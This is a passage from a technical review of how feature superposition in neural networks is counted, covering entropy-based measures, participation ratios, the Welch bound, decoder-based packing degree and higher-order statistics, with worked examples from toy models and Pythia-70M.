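Bereska and colleagues also tested a baseline, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In a toy network, each represented feature has a direction of length close to 1, so the squared norm of the weight matrix is roughly the number of represented features. The baseline also reached a correlation of 0.99 on the toy weights. On the SAE's weights, however, its values ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4, and they had no linear relation to the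 references. Bereska and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which changes the statistics of the SAE's weights. The baseline used the SAE's weights while the entropy measure used its activations, so the result is evidence against counting features from SAE weights, but little evidence on whether entropy is a better formula than a sum of squares.

A correlation of 0.94 also does not show that the scale of F is accurate. Correlation does not change if one list of numbers is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. If the true ratios for four networks were 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the measured ones were 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the correlation would be 1, but the first network would appear to have twice as many features as neurons when it had equal numbers of each. A measure that defines superposition by a threshold of 1 needs an accurate scale as well as a correct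 ranking.

The toy networks are also an easy test of the entropy. Within each network, all features are equally sparse, so those it represents fully should have similar activation masses. The test can therefore hardly distinguish the entropy from a participation ratio over latents, or from a count of latents with more than negligible mass. These counts diverge when some features are thousands of times more common than others, as one would expect in a language model.

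The correlation was stable across most penalty strengths and dictionary sizes that Bereska and colleagues tried, though not at the extremes.

### Compressed programs

Tracr compiles short human-readable programs into transformer weights, so the structure of the resulting networks is known. Bereska and colleagues used it to compile two programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it. They then compressed the networks' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions with a learned matrix, followed by a ReLU that could remove small amounts of interference. They trained each compressed network to reproduce the original's outputs and internal activations.

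The reversal network has about 12 effective features (F) in 45 dimensions (N), so F/N is roughly 0.3. As compression reduced N towards 12, F/N rose to 1. Further compression lowered F in step with N, and eventually the network could no longer do the task. The sorting network behaved the same way, with about 10 effective features. Transformers of the same shape that were trained on examples instead of compiled had the same two counts.

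Bereska and colleagues attribute the ceiling to a lack of sparsity, since operations on sequences need most of their features on every input. They see the result as indirect evidence that F reflects a real limit on capacity, and suggest that its absolute value may be meaningful in such constrained settings.

F, N and the point where performance began to suffer all agree, which is the best evidence in the paper that the scale of F is right, at least when the ratio of F to N is near 1. Bereska and colleagues had hoped to use these networks for a controlled test across a range of superposition levels, but the ratio never went above 1. The networks with known structure therefore provide no check on larger ratios, which a spectral count cannot produce.

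### Dropout, grokking and adversarial training

Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so a network must spread each feature over several neurons. Earlier research found that this makes individual neurons respond to more features, so one might expect F to rise as well. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small networks with hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons. Each input contained three groups of four bits and a signal selecting one group, and the network had to decide whether that group had an odd number of ones.

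F fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate increased, and most sharply in the narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues propose that redundant copies of features use up capacity, so the network keeps fewer features even though each neuron responds to more of them. If they are right, F distinguishes superposition from the mere mixing of features within neurons. But accuracy also fell, so F could have declined because the networks learned less of the task.

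Grokking is a delayed and fairly sudden change in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to give correct answers on new ones. Bereska and colleagues measured F during grokking in a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 on 40% of the possible pairs. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. They interpret the drop as the network replacing a large table of memorised answers, stored in superposition, with a compact rule.

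They compared F with the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's complexity from how the loss behaves near the trained weights. The coefficient declined more smoothly than F, but the two had a correlation of 0.908. The reported setup has 100 checkpoints from one training run with one random seed. Two quantities that both mostly decline over a run will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, so they are not independent samples. The drop in F at the moment of generalisation is more informative than the correlation, but the experiment needs repeating with other seeds and tasks.

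The last application is to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. If superposition caused this weakness, training on such examples should lower F. Bereska and colleagues found that F fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes but as much as doubled on tasks with two, and that wider networks tended towards increases. They conclude that whether F rises or falls depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity, and say that a causal link between superposition and robustness remains to be established.

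### Two values for one layer of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues measured only one language model outside these small tasks, the six-layer Pythia-70M. They measured the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP (the block that processes each token separately) and the residual stream, using existing SAEs for each. The inputs were 20,000 texts from the Pile, a large public dataset, each cut to 512 characters.

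The MLP in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) has the highest count. The paper gives two different values of F for this layer.

| Count for the MLP in layer 1 | Value | Divided by the width (512) |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 32,768 | 64 |
| Latents that fire | about 21,000 | 41 |
| F, according to the figure | about 10,000 | 20 |
| F, according to the text | 5,600 | 11 |

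The same part of the text also describes the layer as having twentyfold compression, which fits the figure but contradicts the 5,600. Bereska and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and as of August 2026 its publication record listed no correction or later version that would resolve the discrepancy.

Rounding cannot explain a gap this large. Bereska and colleagues report that the activation masses follow a power law, with the mass of the latent ranked k proportional to 1/k^a for some exponent a. With 21,000 latents, an exponent of 0.8 gives an F of about 5,400, and an exponent of two thirds gives about 10,300. The two published values would therefore come from distributions with noticeably different exponents. Anyone citing a degree of superposition for this layer has to choose between 11 and 20 or recalculate it from the public SAEs.

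Both values are far above 1, so both indicate superposition if the scale of F is roughly correct. Bereska and colleagues are cautious about that scale. They call F a proxy for the complexity of a representation and recommend using it to compare networks or layers measured under identical settings.

The comparisons in Pythia-70M partly meet that condition, because all the SAEs have the same number of latents. MLP outputs had the highest counts, followed by the residual stream and then attention. Bereska and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that MLPs store knowledge while attention moves information between tokens. Across the layers, F rose early, fell in the middle, rose again and fell at the end. They compare this pattern to the single early peak that other researchers have found in intrinsic dimension. The resemblance is loose, since F rose a second time and the model has only six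 layers.

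## Counting features when their directions are known

In a toy network, the columns of the weight matrix W are the feature directions, so a researcher can count the features from the weights without training a sparse autoencoder. The count still depends on how long a column must be before we say the network represents its feature, and on how accurately a decoder must recover the feature's value.

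### Dimensions per feature

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the activation vector is h = Wx, where x lists the values of the features. The network reconstructs feature i as ReLU(w_i·h + b_i), where w_i is the feature's direction and b_i is a constant bias. If feature i is the only active one, w_i·h equals ‖w_i‖²x_i. Training therefore pushes the squared length of a direction towards 1 if the network keeps the feature and towards 0 if it drops it. The squared Frobenius norm, ‖W‖², is the sum of these squared lengths, so it roughly counts the features the network keeps. If h has N dimensions, N/‖W‖² is the number of dimensions per feature.

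Elhage and colleagues calculated this ratio for networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, over a range of sparsity levels. It tended to stick at 1 and 1/2. A ratio of 1/2 means two features per neuron, which the networks achieved by arranging features in pairs with exactly opposite directions, called antipodal pairs.

The squared lengths are not always close to 1. Elhage and colleagues note that a network can use a negative bias to remove small interference. The bias also shrinks the reconstruction of active features, so the network lengthens their directions to compensate. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained networks with 20 neurons on 160 features, each active on 1% of inputs. The average squared length was about 1.40, so ‖W‖² was about 224 for only 160 features.

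### Shares of a dimension

The ratio N/‖W‖² is an average over the whole network. For a single feature, Elhage and colleagues define the feature dimensionality

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. (D_i has nothing to do with the Hill numbers D_q.) The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. Each member of an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120° to each other, each has an overlap of −1/2 with the other two, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

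In the trained networks, the values of D_i clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular arrangements of directions.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Sum of D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 3 |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly specific to their toy model. But the sum of D_i, shown in the last column, can never exceed the number of dimensions. The triangle and the pentagon both have a sum of 2, so the sum doesn't distinguish three features from five.

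Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved the limit for a quantity they call capacity, C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴/Σ_j (w_i·w_j)². Shi and colleagues point out that this is D_i with the numerator and denominator both multiplied by ‖w_i‖². Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof of the limit. Let λ_k be the nonzero eigenvalues of the N by N matrix WWᵀ, and let a_ik be the squared length of w_i's projection onto eigenvector k. Then ‖w_i‖² is the sum of a_ik over k, and λ_k is the sum of a_ik over i. The proof uses the leverage score of each feature, ℓ_i = Σ_k a_ik/λ_k.

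1. D_i is at most ℓ_i. The denominator of C_i equals Σ_k λ_k a_ik, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that (Σ_k a_ik)² is at most (Σ_k λ_k a_ik)(Σ_k a_ik/λ_k). Dividing both sides by Σ_k λ_k a_ik leaves D_i on the left and ℓ_i on the right.
2. The leverage scores sum to at most N. Summing a_ik/λ_k over the features gives λ_k/λ_k = 1 for each eigenvector, so the total is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and WWᵀ has at most N of them.

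The sum usually reaches this limit in practice. Scherlis and colleagues explain this by treating capacity as N units that training divides among the features. If giving a feature more capacity always lowers the loss, the best network uses all N units.

A network divides its dimensions among features according to their importance and their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is rarely active. Scherlis and colleagues calculated the division exactly for a small network with squared activations. When the kurtosis k is above 3, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above a threshold λ, which depends on the width, and nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1). Features in between get a fraction of a dimension. With a kurtosis of 9, features share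 dimensions if their importance is between λ/4 and λ, and with a kurtosis of 21 the range is λ/10 to λ. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, retrained the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues with one random seed and reported the sum of D_i and the number of features represented.

| Features in the data | Width | Features represented | Sum of D_i |
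|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 16 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 4.99 |
| 100 | 20 | 41 | 19.92 |
| 200 | 20 | 46 | 19.88 |

The sum of D_i is within 1% of the layer's width in every network, while the number of features represented is two to three times as large. The sum therefore measures how many of the layer's dimensions the features use. Comparing it with the number of features shows that features share dimensions, but the features have to be counted separately.

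### Why D_i needs a check on length

Multiplying every direction by the same constant doesn't change D_i, so D_i is a poor measure of how long the directions are. Bal warns that a feature the network has dropped can therefore look fully represented. Bal's example has two neurons, with one feature of length 1 along each, and a third feature with direction (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶). Bal reports a D_i of exactly 1 for the third feature, the same as for a feature with a dimension to itself.

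This example doesn't work with the original definition by Elhage and colleagues, which has the rescaled ŵ_i in the denominator where Bal's formula has w_i. With ŵ_i, the third feature's overlaps with the other two contribute 1/2 each to the denominator, and the numerator is 2 × 10⁻¹², so D_i is practically zero. Scherlis and colleagues likewise note that capacity approaches zero as a direction shrinks, for almost every way of shrinking it.

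The exception is a tiny direction at right angles to all the others. If the only feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 10⁻⁶), the second has a D_i of exactly 1 under the original formula. This can happen only if the longer directions leave a dimension of the layer unused.

Bal's network with 160 features has the opposite problem. Every feature had a D_i of about 0.08, below Bal's cutoff of 0.1 for flagging possibly dropped features, but the squared lengths of about 1.40 showed that the network represented all of them. If the measurements used Bal's formula, the original formula would give about 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.11. The average cannot exceed 20/160 = 0.125, so D_i was low because 160 features were sharing 20 dimensions. Any fixed cutoff on D_i will wrongly flag represented features in a sufficiently crowded layer, which supports Bal's advice to check the squared length as well.

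### The participation ratio of feature lengths

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, count features by applying the participation ratio to the squared lengths of the feature directions:

r = (Σ_i ‖w_i‖²)² / Σ_i ‖w_i‖⁴.

The list has one entry for each of the n features in the data, so r can be as large as n regardless of the width. The formula ignores overlaps between directions, whereas the PR of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ depends on them and cannot exceed N. In Bal's network, r would be close to 160 if the lengths were nearly equal, whereas ‖W‖² is 224.

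Squaring the lengths reduces the influence of weakly represented features. If 100 directions have length 1 and 900 have length 0.1, the PR is 119 for the squared lengths and 331 for the lengths themselves.

Guo and colleagues trained toy networks of many widths on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. One group had directions of appreciable, nearly equal length, and the other had directions of almost zero length. As the width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature, at what Guo and colleagues call the critical width.

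The count r was larger than the width in every network, so all of them were in superposition, including those that dropped most of the features. The ratio r/N was highest near the critical width. Beyond that width, r cannot grow because it has already reached 10,000, so r/N falls as neurons are added.

At the critical width, dropping a feature adds about as much error as keeping it. Dropping a feature adds an error equal to its variance, whatever the width. Keeping it adds error from interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. Guo and colleagues find that the two errors are comparable when the width N is proportional to E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of active features, and their trained networks agree with this scaling.

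The critical width, which is the width needed to represent every feature, is E ln(n/E) times a constant of order 1 that depends on how much the values of active features vary. With n = 10,000 features in the data and E = 50 active at once, E ln(n/E) is 265. Doubling the number of features raises it to 300, while doubling the number active at once raises it to 461. The critical width therefore depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist.

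These results are for equally common features. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the networks represented the common ones first and had to be wider to represent every feature. The directions also had unequal lengths, which puts r somewhat below the number of features represented. Guo and colleagues studied only moderate differences in frequency and did not test language models.

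Because r ignores overlap, it can be large even if the features can't be told apart. If 10,000 features all had the same direction of length 1 in a layer with one neuron, r would be 10,000, but no decoder could identify the active feature. Training on reconstruction error discourages such arrangements.

### Reading the features back

Shi and colleagues propose a count that includes this requirement. They measure how well a decoder recovers a feature by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the feature's average value gives 0. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε and a class of decoders, such as linear ones. The packing degree is based on the largest set of overlapping features that a single decoder from the class can recover with an R² of at least 1 − ε each. It equals the number of features in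 that set divided by the width.

The single neuron described earlier has two opposite features, each active with probability p. The ReLU decoder has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) for each feature, while the best linear decoder has an R² of 1/2. The packing degree is therefore 2 if ReLU decoders are allowed and the features are rare enough, but 0 if only linear decoders are allowed and the tolerance is below 1/2.

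The count depends on the tolerance as much as on the decoder. The ReLU decoder has an R² of 0.958 at p = 0.04 and 0.947 at p = 0.05. With ε = 0.05, this small change in how often the features are active reduces the decoder's count from two features to none.

The count also depends on which features occur together. Shi and colleagues consider three non-negative features arranged as a triangle in two dimensions. If only one is active at a time, a ReLU decoder recovers all three exactly. If all three are active with the same value, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

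The packing degree excludes features that do not overlap with any others. A layer of 512 neurons that represents 512 features at right angles to one another has a packing degree of 0, although every feature is perfectly readable. Counting all readable features would require dropping the overlap requirement.

The linear decoder's limit of 1/2 equals the D_i of each feature in an antipodal pair because capacity is also related to linear decoding. Scherlis and colleagues note that, when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, capacity can be read as the squared correlation between a feature's value and its linear readout w_i·h. Under the same conditions, the R² of the best possible linear decoder is the leverage score ℓ_i from the proof above. The leverage scores sum to at most N, so a linear decoder can recover at most N/(1 − ε) features to within the tolerance ε. For a layer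 of 512 neurons and a tolerance of 0.05, that is 538 features. Counting far more uncorrelated features than neurons therefore requires a nonlinear decoder or a looser standard of accuracy.

One looser standard limits the absolute error. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem by Garg and colleagues (2026) showing that, if few features are active at once, a single linear decoder can read a number of features that grows exponentially with the width, with an error of at most ε in each value. This does not contradict the limit of N/(1 − ε), because a decoder can have a small absolute error and still have a low R². For example, a feature that is 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001. If the decoder is off by 0.1 on every input, its mean squared error is 0.01, ten times the variance, so its R² is about −9.

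The same standard can be applied to the networks of Guo and colleagues. At the critical width, where r/N is highest, the error for a feature that the network keeps is comparable to the feature's variance, so R² may be far below 1. For widths well above the critical one, their formulas give a 1 − R² of roughly 132/N in the setup with 10,000 features. Recovering every feature with an R² of 0.95 would then take about 2,650 neurons, or just under four features per neuron. An R² of 0.9 would take about 1,325 neurons, or between seven and eight features per neuron. In both cases, r is 10,000.

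## Whether a count can exceed the width of the layer

Guo and colleagues counted up to 10,000 features in toy networks with far fewer neurons, but the participation ratio of a layer's activations cannot exceed the layer's width. The same limit applies to every count computed from the eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix.

### The ceiling on spectral counts

The spectral counts always come in the same order, from the stable rank up to the rank of the covariance matrix. That matrix is N by N for a layer of N neurons, so none of these counts can exceed N.

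For the PR, a direct calculation also gives the distance from the ceiling. If the eigenvalues have mean m and standard deviation s, their sum is Nm and the sum of their squares is N(m² + s²), so

PR = N / (1 + (s/m)²).

The eigenvalues 9 and 1 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, so the PR is 2/(1 + (4/5)²) = 2/1.64 ≈ 1.22, as before. The PR equals N only when all the eigenvalues are equal, that is, when the activity has the same variance in every direction.

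An effective number can exceed the number of entries in the list only if its order is negative. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an effective number of 3.3 at order −1, although the list has two entries. A negative order would give the smallest shares the most influence, and none of the measures in this field uses one.

The ceiling is a problem only when someone reads a spectral count as a count of features.

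### Five features with the covariance of two

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents five independent features, each with variance σ². Their directions w_i = (cos θ_i, sin θ_i) point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. The covariance matrix is σ² times the sum of the five matrices w_i w_iᵀ.

The diagonal entries of that sum are the sums of cos²θ_i and sin²θ_i over the five directions, and both equal 5/2. The off-diagonal entry is the sum of cos θ_i sin θ_i, which is zero. The covariance matrix is therefore 2.5σ² times the identity matrix, so its two eigenvalues are equal and every spectral count is exactly 2.

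Five uncorrelated features in a plane, each with variance σ² and pointing to a different corner of a regular pentagon, have the same covariance matrix as two uncorrelated features at right angles, each with variance 2.5σ². No formula that takes only this matrix as its input can tell the two cases apart. The participation ratio is 2 in both, and it is also 2 for uncorrelated features of equal variance arranged on any other regular polygon, even one with a hundred corners.

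The clouds of activity can still look different. If the features are never negative and rarely active, the five features produce a cloud with five spokes and the two features produce one with two. The covariance matrix doesn't preserve the spokes, because it only averages products of pairs of activations.

### The Welch bound

For features with directions of length 1 and equal variances, the ceiling on the PR turns out to be a well-known limit on interference. Let there be M uncorrelated features with variance σ², and let W be the matrix whose columns are their directions. The covariance matrix is C = σ²WWᵀ. Its trace is σ²M, because each direction contributes 1. The trace of C² is σ⁴ times the trace of (WWᵀ)², which equals the trace of (WᵀW)². The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps w_i·w_j, so that trace is the sum of their squares. Dividing tr(C)² by tr(C²) gives

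PR = M² / Σ_{i,j} (w_i·w_j)²,

where the sum includes the M terms with i = j, each equal to 1.

In the pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. The squared overlaps add up to 1.5 per feature, or 7.5 for all five. The five terms with i = j add 1 each, so the denominator is 12.5 and the participation ratio is 25/12.5 = 2.

Since the PR is at most N, the denominator must be at least M²/N. Taking away the M terms with i = j leaves

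Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ M(M − N)/N.

This is the Welch bound on total overlap. Shi and colleagues prove it by applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the same step that shows the PR is at most N. For five features in two dimensions the bound is 7.5, which is the pentagon's total overlap, so no other arrangement has less.

The upper limit on the count and the lower limit on interference are therefore the same inequality. A PR equal to N means that the features overlap as little as possible for their number, but we can't infer that number from the PR.

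Random directions come close to the limit without any training. The squared overlap of two random directions in N dimensions averages 1/N, and substituting this into the formula gives a PR of about MN/(M + N − 1). The table shows this estimate for a layer of 512 neurons.

| Features | PR, random directions | PR, least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 512 |
| 5,120 | 466 | 512 |
| 51,200 | 507 | 512 |

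A participation ratio close to the width is therefore weak evidence that training has arranged the features well. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make a similar argument about the interference that remains with the best possible linear readout. The Welch bound sets a lower limit on that interference too, and they prove that a set of directions reaches it exactly when every feature has the same leverage score.

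Random directions came within 0.05% of the bound in all seven of their tests, with 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension. They also examined 40 published decoder matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All 40 exceeded the bound, by 0.55% to 20%, and had more interference than random directions of the same number and dimension, so their directions were less evenly spread. SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of a model were within 0.7% of the bound, so the excess in the trained models comes from something the models learned. The comparison uses only the decoder matrices and ignores how often each direction is active, so it doesn't determine the PR of the activations.

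### Reading the activations through a ReLU

The maximum count depends on the list of numbers it is computed from. For example, the D by D covariance matrix of an SAE's latents, which records how the latents vary together, can have more than N nonzero eigenvalues.

Bereska and colleagues rejected eigenvalues because, they argued, this matrix also has rank at most N, however large the SAE. They also tried decomposing matrices that record which latents fire together, which they say fails because of the same limit.

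The argument is valid for a linear encoder. If the latents are z = Ah + b, where h is the activation vector with covariance matrix C, then the covariance matrix of the latents is ACAᵀ, and multiplying C by other matrices cannot raise its rank. But the encoder in the paper applies a ReLU after the linear step, so the argument does not apply to it.

Counts computed from SAE latents can exceed the width of the layer, even when the layer has a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's activation x is −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the SAE has two latents, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each latent is 1 on a third of the inputs and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The latents are never active together, so their covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1/3 and 1/9, which give a rank of 2, a PR of 1.6 and an exponentiated entropy of 1.75.

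The difference between the two latents is x and their sum is |x|. Because |x| is not a linear function of x, the latents vary in a second direction that the neuron's own covariance cannot capture.

The pentagon's feature count can also exceed the layer's width of two if the latents use a ReLU. Suppose each of the five features is on (with value 1) for a sixth of the inputs, never two at once, and none is on for the remaining sixth. Five latents of the form ReLU(w_i·h − 0.309) then identify the active feature perfectly, because subtracting 0.309 removes the overlap with the neighbouring directions.

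| List of shares | Participation ratio | Exponentiated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the activation covariance | 2 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues of the latents' covariance | 4.31 | 4.48 |
| Activation masses of the latents | 5 | 5 |

The formulas in the two right-hand columns never differ by more than 0.2, while changing the list more than doubles the count. (A participation ratio over the lengths of the five feature directions would also give 5.)

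Every list has a ceiling at its own length, so F/N can be no larger than D/N, which is 64 for the Pythia-70M dictionaries.

Bereska and colleagues believed in the rank limit, so they gave up a method that might have been useful. They wanted to detect features that the SAE had split into several latents, reasoning that latents which always fire together are probably fragments of one feature. The eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix would detect this. If two latents have identical activations with variance v, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2v and 0, so the pair counts as one.

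The method would miss a different kind of splitting, in which each fragment fires on its own subset of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe an example from GPT-2 small, where Makelov and colleagues (2025) found a binary property of the prompt spread over at least ten latents, most of which fired on separate sets of prompts. Such latents vary separately, so each would add its own eigenvalue.

### Similarities between inputs

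A count can also exceed N without a dictionary if it is based on similarities between inputs instead of neurons. For P inputs, the similarities between all pairs form a P by P matrix, which has P eigenvalues. If the similarity is the dot product of the two activation vectors after subtracting the average vector, the nonzero eigenvalues are proportional to those of the covariance matrix, so the count still cannot exceed N. If the similarity is a nonlinear function of the two vectors, called a nonlinear kernel, the count can exceed N.

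The Gaussian kernel is a common choice. It gives two inputs whose activation vectors are a distance d apart a similarity of exp(−d²/2s²), where the researcher chooses the width s. Every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the PR of the table is

PR = P² / Σ_{i,j} k_ij²,

where k_ij is the similarity of inputs i and j. This has the same form as the formula for overlapping features, with inputs in place of features.

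Suppose a single neuron takes the values 0 through 9, one for each of ten inputs. With a kernel width of 0.3, the participation ratio is 10.0. It falls to 5.9 at a width of 1, 2.3 at a width of 3 and 1.2 at a width of 10. The neuron is the same in all four cases, and it may represent only one quantity, such as brightness.

The kernel count is thus the number of inputs that the layer keeps distinct at the chosen resolution, which can be far larger than N. Shi and colleagues point out that if each neuron's activation lies between −R and R, and values are distinguishable when they differ by at least δ, then N neurons have at most (1 + 2R/δ)^N distinguishable states. For activations between −1 and 1 with a resolution of 0.1, this is 21 states for one neuron, 441 for two and over 16 trillion for ten. A layer that keeps a million inputs distinct may represent only a handful of features, since a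 few features in different combinations can produce a million activation vectors.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of the neurons in a brain region, and the PR computed directly from those recordings cannot exceed the number of neurons in the sample. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives a bias-corrected formula that estimates the PR the activity would have with infinitely many neurons and inputs. This PR can exceed the number of recorded neurons. In a simulated test, each neuron's activity was a randomly weighted sum of 50 independent quantities, plus noise, and the estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

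Chun and colleagues say the correction for missing neurons should make no difference in an artificial network, where researchers can record every neuron. It had almost no effect when they applied it to Llama 3, whose layers are 4,096 wide.

It can have a large effect, however, if the spectrum is nearly flat. When all neurons have the same variance, the correction for missing neurons amounts to

corrected PR = PR × (N − 1)/(N − PR).

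This is the formula for random directions, solved for M. A layer of 512 neurons with a PR of 466 would have a corrected PR of about 5,200, close to the 5,120 random features in the table above. The corrected PR seems to give the number of features in superposition.

The corrected PR can exceed the layer's width because it treats the 512 neurons as a sample from an infinitely wide layer, where random feature directions would not overlap. This requires each neuron to weight the features at random, independently of the other neurons. The pentagon does not meet this requirement. Its PR is exactly 2 in a layer of 2 neurons, so the formula divides by zero and the corrected PR is infinite. Two orthogonal features also give an infinite corrected PR. The correction still uses only second-order statistics, so it can distinguish a hundred features from a thousand only by relying on the assumption about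 the weights.

The method is also very sensitive near the ceiling, where a rise in PR from 466 to 507 in the table corresponds to ten times as many features. Far below the ceiling, the correction changes the PR very little. If the PR of about 10 that Oskin measured in layers of width 768 came from a layer with equal variances, the corrected value would be 10.1.

Even where the assumption holds, the result is an effective number of features. If the features have random directions but unequal variances, the same derivation gives the participation ratio of the feature variances in place of M. Thousands of rare features would barely change this ratio if a few common ones carried most of the variance.

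### Fourth-order statistics

A covariance averages products of two activations. Averages of products of three or more contain further information unless the activations are normally distributed, because the mean and covariance describe a normal distribution completely. If the five pentagon features are independent and normally distributed, their activations have the same distribution as those of two orthogonal normal features, so no statistic of any order can distinguish the two cases.

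Sparse features are far from normally distributed, and higher-order methods can use this. Independent component analysis (ICA) models the data as a sum of independent, non-normal sources and estimates their directions. ICA is called overcomplete when there are more sources than dimensions.

A common starting point is the fourth cumulant, which for a quantity with mean zero is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance. It is zero for a normal distribution, and the fourth cumulants of independent quantities add. If M independent features with directions w_i each have fourth cumulant κ, the activity along a unit direction u has fourth cumulant κ Σ_i (u·w_i)⁴.

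This sum does distinguish the pentagon from two orthogonal features. With two orthogonal features, the sum is 1 along either one and falls to 1/2 halfway between them, so a search for the directions with the largest sum would find both. For the pentagon, the sum is 15/8 in every direction. The activity of the five features therefore has no preferred direction up to fourth order, so the search cannot find them.

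One can count the features by arranging the cumulants of all combinations of four neurons in an N² by N² matrix and finding its rank. Feature i adds a term built from the products of pairs of coordinates of w_i, including squares. There are N(N + 1)/2 distinct products, so the rank is at most that number. The rank equals the number of features if their lists of products are linearly independent.

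| Features in two neurons | Rank of covariance | Rank of fourth-order matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 2 | 2 |
| Three in a triangle | 2 | 3 |
| Five in a pentagon | 2 | 3 |

For two neurons, the maximum count rises from 2 to 3, which is enough for the triangle but not for the pentagon. For 512 neurons, it rises from 512 to 131,328, so in principle a fourth-order method could count many times more features than neurons.

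The matrix for 512 neurons has about 17 billion entries even after merging duplicate rows and columns. Each entry averages fourth-degree products of activations, so it depends heavily on rare, extreme values. Noise in the estimates would make all the eigenvalues nonzero, so the researcher would need a cutoff or another effective number to get a count.

The assumption of independence is a more basic problem. If activity is normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, except that its overall scale varies from input to input, the neurons are uncorrelated but not independent, because they tend to have large activations on the same inputs. In two dimensions, the fourth-order matrix of this activity is proportional to that of the pentagon. In a layer of 512 neurons, it has the full rank of 131,328. A researcher who assumed independent sources would infer more than a hundred thousand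 features from variation in scale alone. A fourth-order count therefore requires some check that the activity is a sum of independent parts.

### Certifying superposition from activations alone

Each method that can give a count above the layer's width N uses something besides the activations, such as a dictionary, a kernel width, random weights or independent sources. Elhage and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a test could certify from a layer's activations alone that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

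The neuron that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 suggests why such a test must depend on what one means by a feature. Suppose the neuron outputs −1 for cold weather, 0 for mild and 1 for hot. It represents one feature if temperature is the feature, and two if "cold" and "hot" are separate features that never occur together. The activations are the same under both descriptions, so a test that uses only the activations must give the same answer for both. The PR of 1.6 for the two ReLU latents doesn't show whether the neuron represents one feature or two, because the example was set up with two latents.

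Shi and colleagues reach a compatible verdict in their survey of fifty open questions about superposition. They class this question as "reformulated", meaning that it needs a more explicit target before anyone can answer it. The answer depends on a list of features, a tolerance for error and a class of decoders. Given these, one can calculate the packing degree and see whether the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions. The survey also classes the question of how many features a model has as "reformulated", because the number of features a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read together and the number a network can compute are different quantities.

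Shi and colleagues cite Kendiukhov (2026), who studied two models of single-cell biology using dictionaries of 82,525 and 24,527 latents. Of these latents, 99.8% did not appear among the leading singular vectors of the activations, which Kendiukhov interprets as evidence of superposition. But a layer of width N has at most N singular vectors, all perpendicular to one another, so most directions in a large and varied dictionary must differ from them, whether or not the network uses those directions.

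A dictionary is also an unreliable source for the missing list of features. Shi and colleagues cite tests by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which the features were known, and an SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 feature directions. Recovery was almost complete when the data were generated and the directions were matched in a different way.

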